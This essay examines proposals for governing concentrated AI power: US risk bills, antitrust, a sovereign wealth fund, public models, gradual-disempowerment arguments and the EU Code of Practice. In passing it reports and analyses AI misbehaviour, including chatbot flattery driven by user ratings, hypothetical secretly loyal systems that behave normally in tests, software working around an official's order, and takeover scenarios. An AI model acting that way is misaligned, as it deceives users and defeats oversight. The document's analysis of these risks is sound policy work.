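Risk rules could still unintentionally shift market share towards the largest companies. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.4 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $5 billion and 40 per cent from one that earns $50 million. The lighter duties for smaller companies reduce this effect, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can presumably afford the cost.

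The July bill also left a political judgement to the inspectors. They would assess whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels" of protection, which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Chauncey Starr thought society should make that sort of judgement, but under the bill a private organisation would make it, licensed by the government and paid by the developer. The definition also leaves out whether the people who get the benefits are the ones who bear the risk. Trahan and the other sponsors evidently worried about the inspectors' loyalties, because they wanted a yearly report to Congress on how independent the inspectors were of the AI industry.

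An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days at a time. If the company objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, so the burden of proof would fall on the government. The MONITOR Act would instead put that burden on the company by requiring approval before any model is released.

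The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in decisions that owners now make. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities or how many resources companies put into developing them. That would restrict every American lab at once, as the penalty in the two-lab game restricted both labs. Ownership would not change, but owners would no longer set the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

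The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act openly say that AI companies have been making the decisions. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), adding that the companies "write their own rules". The draft does fairly well on the four checks for depoliticization, since it identifies the companies, treats the danger as avoidable and moves decisions from private firms to a public body. It does worst on remedies, because it offers none for the ownership of AI.

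That gap matters for the risk rules because powerful companies can influence how Congress writes them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model even harder.

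### Antitrust and the deals between cloud companies and labs

Antitrust law treats concentrated power as a problem of market competition. The AI Now Institute has argued for years that training a leading model takes data centres that very few companies own, so the owners can influence which developers compete and can charge all of them. In its view, the big cloud companies benefit whether or not any particular AI product succeeds.

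In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The cloud companies had invested billions in the labs in return for shares, a portion of the labs' revenue and rights to be consulted. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

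Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $3 billion of it in the investor's data centres. The investor gets a $4 billion stake for $1 billion plus the cost of running the machines, and can report $3 billion of extra sales. The FTC's staff worried that such deals could make it hard for a lab to change supplier, and could give a cloud company sensitive information about a lab that competes with it. Their report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

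In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. A company can therefore get much of what a takeover would give it without being subject to merger law.

In their case against Google's search monopoly, American prosecutors asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI firms, including Anthropic. They dropped the request in March 2025, saying it might have unintended consequences. That September the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini AI app, among other products. The government had filed the case in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. So one weakness of antitrust is that an industry can change a lot while a case is in court.

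People worried about AI safety have a different objection, that more rivals mean more racing. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, two evenly matched and fully hostile teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If a judge split one of them into two equal teams, then by the same formula each of the three teams would take a third of full precautions, and the chance of disaster would rise to 67 per cent.

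This applies to breaking up a lab, which hardly anyone proposes. Separating a cloud company from a lab doesn't change the number of labs. Over time it might add competitors by letting start-ups buy computing power on equal terms, but it would also remove an investor with its own reasons to rush the lab's products to market. The model can't show which effect would be larger, because its teams are all independent and have no investors.

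The objection also concerns cooperation, because American law bans competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A pact between labs to delay new models could look like a cartel even if every lab was sincere. Congress could exempt such pacts, as it did farmers' cooperatives in 1922, or pass a law like the SAFE AI Act, which would slow all the labs without any agreement between them. So antitrust is much easier to combine with a legal limit on the race than with the voluntary slowdown that Amodei called for in September.

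Even a successful antitrust policy would not address some complaints about concentrated power. Five AI companies of equal size would charge less than a monopoly would, but their customers might still replace the same bookkeepers with AI, and the companies' shareholders would still decide what to build.

### Half the shares in every large AI company

Senator Sanders's bill would change who makes those decisions. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a tax that companies pay in stock. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to a public fund, so each existing share would represent half as much of the company. If the company later issued more shares, for instance to its staff, it would have to give the fund the same number.

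The fund would get half of every class of share, including any with extra votes. A founder with 60 per cent of the votes would be left with 30. The fund would have 50 per cent of the votes, enough to block a decision that needs a majority but not enough to pass one without another shareholder's support.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, AI models or advanced robots. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that this would include Tesla, Nvidia and Dell as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. (The headline is wrong about the money, because the payment would be yearly.)

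Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund's value could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people.

The source of the cash is less clear. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Because private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. If they paid dividends of 1 per cent of their value, the fund would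 receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

Congress would also have to vote for the payments each year, and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. Alaska has paid residents from an oil fund for decades, and each received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The senator's office promises that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would not lose money it had invested, because it would have paid nothing for its shares, but if share prices fell by a quarter, the fund would shrink to $5.25 trillion and the yearly payment to about $770.

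Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and publish all their votes at least once a quarter. They could not own stock in AI companies, and they could not work for one for five years after leaving the commission, which addresses the revolving door that Alesina and Tabellini worried about. In these respects they would be more accountable than current company boards.

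The bill is meant to take power from a few billionaires, but its weak point is that it could concentrate that power in the White House. The president would pick the commissioners from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up, so one party could write all seven lists, although no more than four commissioners could belong to it. The bill lets a president dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection would probably fail under the Supreme Court's June ruling on independent agencies. A president could then fire commissioners for how they voted and gain a great deal of influence over half the votes in every large AI company.

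The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This is a sensible protection against a state-run cartel, but it also means that the commission could not vote to slow all the labs together, although it would own half of each. If it slowed only one, the others would take the lead. Senator Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but his bill would have to be combined with something like the SAFE AI Act to make that possible.

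On antitrust, the bill is bolder than any competition authority has been. AI companies would have 90 days to separate from all other kinds of business. They could no longer belong to a firm outside AI, or share directors or form joint ventures with one. Microsoft would probably have to give up its stake in OpenAI. The deadline is very short, since AT&T took about two years to carry out the break-up of its telephone monopoly that it agreed to in 1982. Because the bill counts data centres, chips and models as one kind of business, Google could keep all three in a single new company, and the AI Now Institute's complaint about cloud companies and labs would still apply to it.

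### Whether AI is like oil

Senator Sanders justifies the tax by comparing AI to a natural resource. His bill calls AI "a public resource" that draws its value from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, which companies have "essentially stolen". Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute replies that Norway and Alaska built their funds with money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

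DeHaven has a point, but the comparison also has a problem. If companies took people's writing without permission, they owe the writers, but an equal payment to everybody would give a novelist the same as someone who had never published a word. It is also odd to charge Nvidia, a chipmaker, for other companies' use of books. If Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion, its half would come to $2.5 trillion, more than a third of the fund. A simpler justification, which wouldn't require anyone to have stolen anything, would be that the public should have a say over companies this powerful.

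### Whether the state would come to want high share prices

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, agree with Senator Bernie Sanders that AI concentrates power and wealth dangerously. But in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government that owned half of the industry would want it to grow, and so would have reasons to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI whether or not it suited the task. Their example is Norway, whose fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They say this has not made the companies greener and has made the government more reluctant to act on climate change.

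Sanders and Schneier fear that the commission will care too much about profit, but Reason makes nearly the opposite complaint. Under the bill, the fund's directors could vote for public goals even against a company's financial interests, and Reason expects this to ruin the companies, and the fund with them.

The bill's protection for its directors weakens the comparison with Norway, whose fund has to aim for a good return. But the yearly payment works against that protection. If the commission stopped AI companies from selling a tool that would replace a million call-centre workers, and the fund's value fell by 10 per cent, everyone's payment would fall by about $100, or $400 for a family of four. Most voters don't work in call centres, and they would complain to politicians about the smaller payment.

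Sanders and Schneier also suspect that AI billionaires are open to public ownership because they expect favourable policies in return, but offer no evidence beyond the billionaires' apparent interest. Interest in public ownership extends well beyond the senator's allies. In June 2026, President Trump said that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner, and that he would soon discuss government stakes with AI companies. OpenAI had earlier proposed, in a policy paper, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Trump also ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and his administration has taken stakes in steel, rare-earth and chip companies. DeHaven notes that no formal fund existed and that an executive order could not create one.

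OpenAI has reportedly considered a stake of 5 per cent. If every company in the senator's estimate gave the public that much instead of 50, the fund would hold about $700 billion and could pay each person roughly $100 a year. A 5 per cent shareholder can block almost nothing, so the public would get some money but no control. The government would still gain when share prices rose. It would also still buy from these companies, tax them and perhaps have to prosecute them, which is DeHaven's other objection. A small stake without votes would therefore provide little of the benefit the senator wants, while keeping most of the drawback that Sanders and Schneier describe.

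Roll Call described the senator's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will take control in January 2027, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto it.

### Public models

Sanders and Schneier would pursue the senator's two aims separately. To raise money, they favour taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use. An energy tax would give the government no reason to care about a company's share price, although a government that relies on the revenue may not want the data centres to close.

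To address control of AI, Sanders and Schneier propose an "AI Public Option": models that public institutions build and run in competition with private ones. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers used appropriately licensed data and existing public computers that run on renewable power. Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best private models on performance, but they think it is far ahead on transparency and on compliance with copyright and other EU rules.

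A public model puts pressure on companies only in tasks it does well. If Apertus could draft a town council's routine letters, no company could charge the council much for the same service. The council would still have to buy a private model for harder work, at whatever price the company set. To keep a public model close to the best, a government would have to spend enormous sums on chips, most of them from Nvidia. A public model would also give the government some power over what the model tells people, which is a reason to have universities run it, as the Swiss do.

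### Technology problems and capitalism problems

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay on the website Schneier on Security, draws a distinction that helps in choosing among these responses. It counts an AI that mixes up facts or falls for stupid tricks as a technological problem. It treats who benefits from AI, who pays for its electricity and whether publishers lose their revenue as questions about incentives in a capitalist system. For example, the same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors.

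The essay criticizes proposals to pause AI research, halt data centres and have the government screen models because they address the technology and leave out the social problems behind it. This criticism seems hasty. Councils have halted data centres because of electricity costs, which the essay counts as a capitalism problem. Limiting how fast companies may develop their models also changes the market incentive to rush.

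Some problems belong to both kinds. The essay lists flattery, AI models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as a technological problem, but also says that developers choose to train models this way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in trials liked it, and OpenAI released it.

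The training signal was a technical fault. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so training a model to earn more of these ratings makes it more agreeable. A publicly owned lab using the same signal would get the same result. Better engineering alone would not solve the problem either, because a company that earns more when users return has a reason to keep some of the flattery even if its engineers can remove it. OpenAI withdrew the update once the flattery became embarrassing, but milder flattery might never be embarrassing enough to make a company withdraw it.

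None of the responses to concentrated power handles flattery well alone. Flattery would rarely cause 50 deaths in one incident, so the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. Antitrust might make it worse if more companies competed for the same users by pleasing them. Commissioners with half the votes could tell a company to stop, but every citizen's payment would depend partly on how many users the company kept. Developers of a public model would not need to keep users coming back, so they could make it blunt, but people who enjoy flattery could use another model. Engineers could devise a test of whether people made better decisions after using a model for a month, and legislators could then require every company to run the test and publish the results.

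## When "humanity" loses power, which people gain it?

Senator Sanders, his critics and the antitrust campaigners disagree about who should control advanced AI, but they all assume that some people will. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans it. Critics of this argument suspect that saying "humanity" would lose power obscures which people would gain it. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues made a similar complaint about commentators who wrote as if AI affected everyone alike.

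### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why institutions serve people. People steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army, so they have to keep people fairly healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this need probably matters more than the open steering. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

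People can buy coffee because they earn money from work that somebody wants. If AI does the work for less, most of that money stops going to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, demand from AI operations raises the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

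Culture has also depended on people. A custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea can spread without thriving human followers.

The state's need for people is easiest to see in its revenue. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 from taxes on people's work, and everyone stops working for a month in protest. The government loses nearly 7 per cent of a year's revenue, and its offices close. Now suppose AI companies pay most of the tax, and people's work brings in only $10 of every $100. The same protest costs the government less than 1 per cent, and AI systems keep the offices open. Kulveit and colleagues compare this second situation to that of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

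These changes would reinforce each other. Companies that save money by replacing staff can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising, which helps them replace more. Fixing one system can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI to support everyone, people depend on a government that no longer needs them. Senator Sanders's fund would have this problem if its yearly payment ever grew large enough to live on.

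### What happens to the owners

Kulveit and colleagues do mention people who would gain. They expect companies that replace workers to gain economic power, and AI-equipped police and armies to strengthen governments. They note that rentier states buy the loyalty of "social elites and the military". They also warn that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. But they mention only briefly that AI could "concentrate power among a small group of humans", which they say the debate often focuses on already, before turning to the possibility that AI systems themselves will end up with power.

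After that, Kulveit and colleagues mostly write about humans as a single group, and this affects what they want to measure. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. For now, people or organisations own the AI systems that earn money. If a company's AI earns $10 billion and three people own the company, an "AI share" would credit the $10 billion to AI and leave out the three owners. The measure would make sense if AI systems kept what they earned, and Kulveit and colleagues think some may effectively come to own themselves. Their remedies include progressive taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own, but no limit on how much of the industry one person may own.

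Some readers of the paper have therefore objected that its mechanism would concentrate power in a few humans rather than take it from everyone. Shareholders already collect profits from companies whose daily business they know little about, and they would presumably still do so if AI ran those companies. For every human to lose power, something would have to go wrong for the owners too, and the objectors don't see what that would be. They also ask why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building more data centres.

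One answer is that ownership does not guarantee control. A chief executive who dislikes a practice that keeps the company competitive can end it there, but rivals will continue it. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting from a strong position. This gives today's shareholders good reason to worry, but the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows power passing from one human group to another.

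The two outcomes could also happen in sequence, with some people gaining power first and losing it later. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes such a case. At first, a financial firm that trades with AI beats its competitors, and politicians with AI advisers win elections. Others copy them. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

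### Whether anyone would fight back

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already described a related danger, "accumulative" existential risk. In her scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage, but together they weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe such as a sudden AI takeover.

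Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the same objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", and both include only feedback loops that make matters worse. Jedlička thinks this leaves out conflict and people's ability to organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. The workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

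Jedlička expects AI entrepreneurs to find allies among people whose living depends on the industry, including employees of AI companies and of the firms that serve them. He imagines people who have lost jobs or independence to AI opposing them. The outcome would differ between the European Union, China and the United States, because they have different institutions for absorbing or suppressing such a conflict. He also points out that a prediction can defeat itself. Warnings about AI may provoke enough resistance to redirect it, and he calls a reaction on that scale a "social singularity". Talk of an AI race can have the opposite effect and help to start one.

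The objection is fair to the general picture but overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect AI surveillance to stop protests early, strikers to lose their leverage, and companies to evade costly rules. They also propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and say intervention is still possible. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether resistance would succeed. The history of machine-breaking does not settle this, and Jedlička grants that the direct effects of those revolts were often short-lived.

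The halts to data-centre construction in New York and elsewhere show that opponents of AI can win now. But they won while governments still needed their votes and taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about what happens when governments no longer need either. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. If both are right, it matters a great deal that people use their leverage before they lose it, and a scenario that leaves out opponents gives them little reason to do so.

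### Three different claims

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of power that people might lose. *Power to* is the capacity to do things, such as find a home or build a good life. *Power over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to do more, and so do the patients. Power over people always means that someone is subject to it, although it can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach directs players who have agreed to it. So if AI systems or their owners can do more, it doesn't follow that other people can do less.

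Bales separates three kinds of loss. People suffer *domination* when someone has illegitimate power over them, *incapacitation* when they can no longer build a decent life, and *disenfranchisement* when they have no influence over where civilisation is going. A population that lived well on payments from AI profits could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. This is close to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

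Bales also lists three ways humans could lose power: AI systems might seize it, a group of humans might use AI to seize it, or the world might become too complex for anyone to understand and shape. He examines only the first, but his list separates three possibilities that the phrase "human disempowerment" combines.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so whether control has been lost depends on whose goals one means and at what level. A government that uses AI to restrict speech gains control at its citizens' expense. Several parties can also lose control at once. In late 2025 three companies handled 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a single fault could disrupt many firms together without benefiting anyone. People can also lose control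 without an AI system gaining any. For example, a court that receives more AI-generated evidence than it can check becomes worse at finding the truth.

Suppose a country's tax office uses AI to choose whom to audit, and the AI keeps choosing small shops and passing over large companies.

- *AI systems gain* if the minister orders a change and the software works around the order.
- *Some humans gain* if the minister or the supplier could change the rule tomorrow but likes the result.
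- *Nobody steers* if the minister and the supplier would both prefer a different rule, but banks, accountants and courts have built their own systems around this one and nobody can change it alone.

A shopkeeper facing a third audit could not tell which of these had happened, but the best response would depend on it, because a new minister would solve the problem only if the old one had been protecting the rule.

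### Coups that need fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, concentrate on the humans who might gain. Their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from much the same fact as Kulveit and colleagues, that rulers need other people's cooperation. Anyone who wants to seize a state usually needs soldiers and officials to go along with it, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet forces did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of this obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which that might happen:

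- *Open loyalty.* A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even against the law.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone who helps to build an AI system gives it a hidden allegiance. The system behaves normally in tests, and the army and government agencies adopt it without knowing.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people in a leading AI company or government project keep the most capable systems for themselves, and so can plan and act far more effectively than anyone trying to stop them.

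A perfectly obedient AI system would suit the plotters best, so keeping AI under its developers' control would not solve this problem. The remedies include rules that AI systems must not help anyone seize power illegitimately, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent bodies instead of one. Outsiders would have to take part in the audits, because the head of an AI company might want a secretly loyal system.

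*AI-Enabled Coups* does well at identifying who makes the decisions, since it discusses political leaders, company heads and military officials. Its weakness is that it describes something that hasn't happened, so its argument rests on what stopped earlier coups and on AI becoming able to replace the people who stopped them. It also deals mainly with people who capture the state and gives less attention to companies that gain influence lawfully through sales and lobbying.

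### What chat records can show

Researchers have begun to measure a much smaller kind of disempowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They used AI models to rate whether each conversation might lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic.

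Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent), often when the chatbot emphatically confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent messages the chatbot had written for them and then regretted it. In separate data from users who gave feedback, conversations with moderate or severe risks received more approval than average. This fits OpenAI's experience that training a model on such ratings made it too flattering.

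These figures don't show that humans are losing control of society. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, and they describe the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural. The study also can't show who gains power. A man who breaks up with his girlfriend because a chatbot called her toxic has lost something, but neither the chatbot nor Anthropic has gained power over the country.

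Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment, with about 5,000 users of the social network X, that bears more directly on this question. Switching on X's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. If a feed moves millions of people the same way, some politicians will benefit. But comparing two feeds can't show whether anyone designed the algorithm to do this, so some people may have gained without anyone intending the shift.

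### How to tell the three apart

The most useful evidence would come from conflicts, because as long as everyone likes what an AI system does, nobody finds out who could change it. Researchers could collect cases in which a minister, a board or a group of voters tried to reverse something AI systems were doing, and record who succeeded and what they lost in doing so.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Remedies |
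|---|---|---|
| AI systems gain | Even owners and ministers cannot make a system stop, or AI systems keep money and spend it on ends no person chose | Better training and oversight, tested ways to switch systems off, limits on what AI may own |
| Some humans gain | A small group can reverse AI decisions and others cannot, and the results keep favouring that group | Shared access, audits for hidden loyalties, limits on ownership and stronger legislatures and courts |
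| Nobody steers | People at the top want a change too, but no one can make it alone | Rules that bind everyone at once, international agreements, human staff who can take over |

The financial company Klarna shrank its workforce and credited AI chatbots, which it said were handling two thirds of its customer-service chats. It later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. Its managers could still change course, but people who had lost jobs there, or never got them, could not reverse the decision themselves. This fits the claim that some humans gain power, but it concerns only one company and an AI system that turned out to be worse than the staff. A harder test would be a company that wanted its staff back even though the AI was better and its rivals were still using AI.

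Many cases like Klarna's would still not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because 80,000 Hours expects early adopters to be in control at first. Researchers would have to repeat the exercise every few years to see whether reversals were becoming rarer or more expensive. If owners could still reverse decisions easily after AI had taken over most of the work, the claim that everyone loses would look much weaker. In the meantime, the results would help voters see who could still be asked to change course.

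The remedies also conflict with one another. Making AI systems obey their owners more reliably would help prevent the systems from seizing power, but it would also help anyone planning a coup. Giving several independent companies equally strong systems would make a coup harder, but it would add competitors to a race that none of them can slow alone. A single international body with authority over all of them could slow the race, but whoever captured it would have more power than any company has now.

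Some rules would help with more than one of these problems. For example, a law could limit a country's military AI systems to carrying out lawful orders and let judges and opposition legislators inspect the instructions built into them. This would reduce the danger of a coup without giving the systems goals of their own. It would not help if every country felt forced to let AI make decisions faster than judges could review them, because solving that problem would take an agreement between the countries.

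## Do systemic-risk rules turn political questions into company procedures?

The 27 members of the European Union (EU) have a rare international agreement on controlling advanced AI. Their AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of the most capable models, including American companies that sell in Europe, to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Critics say the rules let companies decide what counts as a danger to society. Defenders reply that making companies write down their judgements gives other people something to challenge.

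### From the legal definition to the company's report

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The risk must also affect the EU market significantly, because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it.

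The phrase "society as a whole" could cover mass unemployment or a private monopoly, but "specific to the high-impact capabilities" could exclude both, because firms dismissed workers and built monopolies long before powerful AI existed.

The practical details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they obey the Act. Nearly 1,000 participants had a say in it, according to Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*. Independent experts chaired the work, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), matters only to what the European Commission calls a small number of providers. Before such a company puts a model on the market, it has to go through five steps:

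1. *Identify.* The company always treats four risks as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also lists other risks and decides which of them are systemic.
2. *Assess.* It tests the model, writes scenarios, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate".
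3. *Set acceptance levels.* It defines measurable tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and justifies where it draws the line.
4. *Mitigate.* If the risk is above the line, it adds safeguards or holds the model back, and then assesses it again.
5. *Report.* It sends its reasons and test results to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the day the model goes on sale. The office may allow a short delay.

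The company judges first, but the Commission can overrule it. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, test a model, make a company restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. Under the Act's timetable the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026, and the AI Office had promised signatories a year's grace before then. Torchio and Goodgeri doubted that the office had enough staff to enforce the rules, and noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had 250.

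The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies have to publish a summary of their reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Job loss and concentrated power in the drafts

The first of the Code's three drafts, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, with economic stability only among further effects that companies might consider. The second, which Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025) opened for comment until January 2025, cut the list to five. Companies also had to consider "additional risks", including effects on economic stability and the failures that could follow if everyone relied on a few models. Neither list named job loss or concentrated power.

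Oliver, Peukert and colleagues chose the five partly by asking whether international bodies already recognised each risk and whether a model provider could assess it. The second criterion makes it harder for structural risks to qualify. A developer can test whether its model helps someone make a virus, but not how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs, because that depends on employers, their competitors and the tax code. EU law therefore uses "systemic" mainly for dangers that a company can look for in its own model.

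The third draft, from March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination to an optional list. Torchio and Goodgeri quote the list's heading as "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks".

Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the final Code for ending this hierarchy, but the text still contains one. Every company must treat the four specified risks as systemic, while any other risk counts only if the company concludes that it does. "Concentration of power" and "economic security" are now among about a dozen examples that companies must draw on when they list risks to consider, so a company has to consider concentrated power but may then decide that it isn't a systemic risk. Job loss is not among the examples, and although a company could treat it as part of economic security, it doesn't have to mention it.

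Take again a company whose AI runs payroll and benefits in a country's ministries. Its staff put concentration of power on the first list, then ask whether the risk is specific to the model's capabilities. They may decide that the ministries depend on the company because of long contracts and the cost of switching, rather than the model's capabilities. In that case the risk doesn't count as systemic and the analysis stops.

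If the company decides that the ministries' dependence is a systemic risk, it has to say how much of that risk is acceptable, and it can choose its own criteria if measurable tiers don't suit. Samwald and colleagues' examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training a model to refuse some requests and limiting early access to vetted users. None of these would make the ministries less dependent. The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but it would not have to report tripling its prices.

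### Who wanted what on the list

The loudest objections concerned fundamental rights. The European arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly. The Act mentions discrimination and privacy, and a widely used model can spread existing harms much further even if it creates no new ones. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society participants added that independent evaluators would examine only the risks the company had chosen.

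Companies mostly wanted fewer requirements. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, criticized provisions that were too complex and went beyond the Act. The platform Hugging Face liked the clearer rules on release decisions but objected to the choice of required risks and wanted more attention to immediate ones. Torchio and Goodgeri report that the US government pressured the Commission, and that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found industry had privileged access to meetings. Meta refused to sign the final Code.

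The drafters made some risks optional because, they said, other laws dealt with them better. They mentioned the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms from abusing their position. CDT replied that this law covers only companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and that there is no agreement on how it applies to general-purpose models. CDT was writing about rights, but its point is stronger for concentrated power, because one would expect competition law to address it.

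CDT's seven-page objection never mentions jobs or who owns AI. The argument over the list was largely about discrimination, privacy and copyright, so the drafters were not resisting a campaign on behalf of workers.

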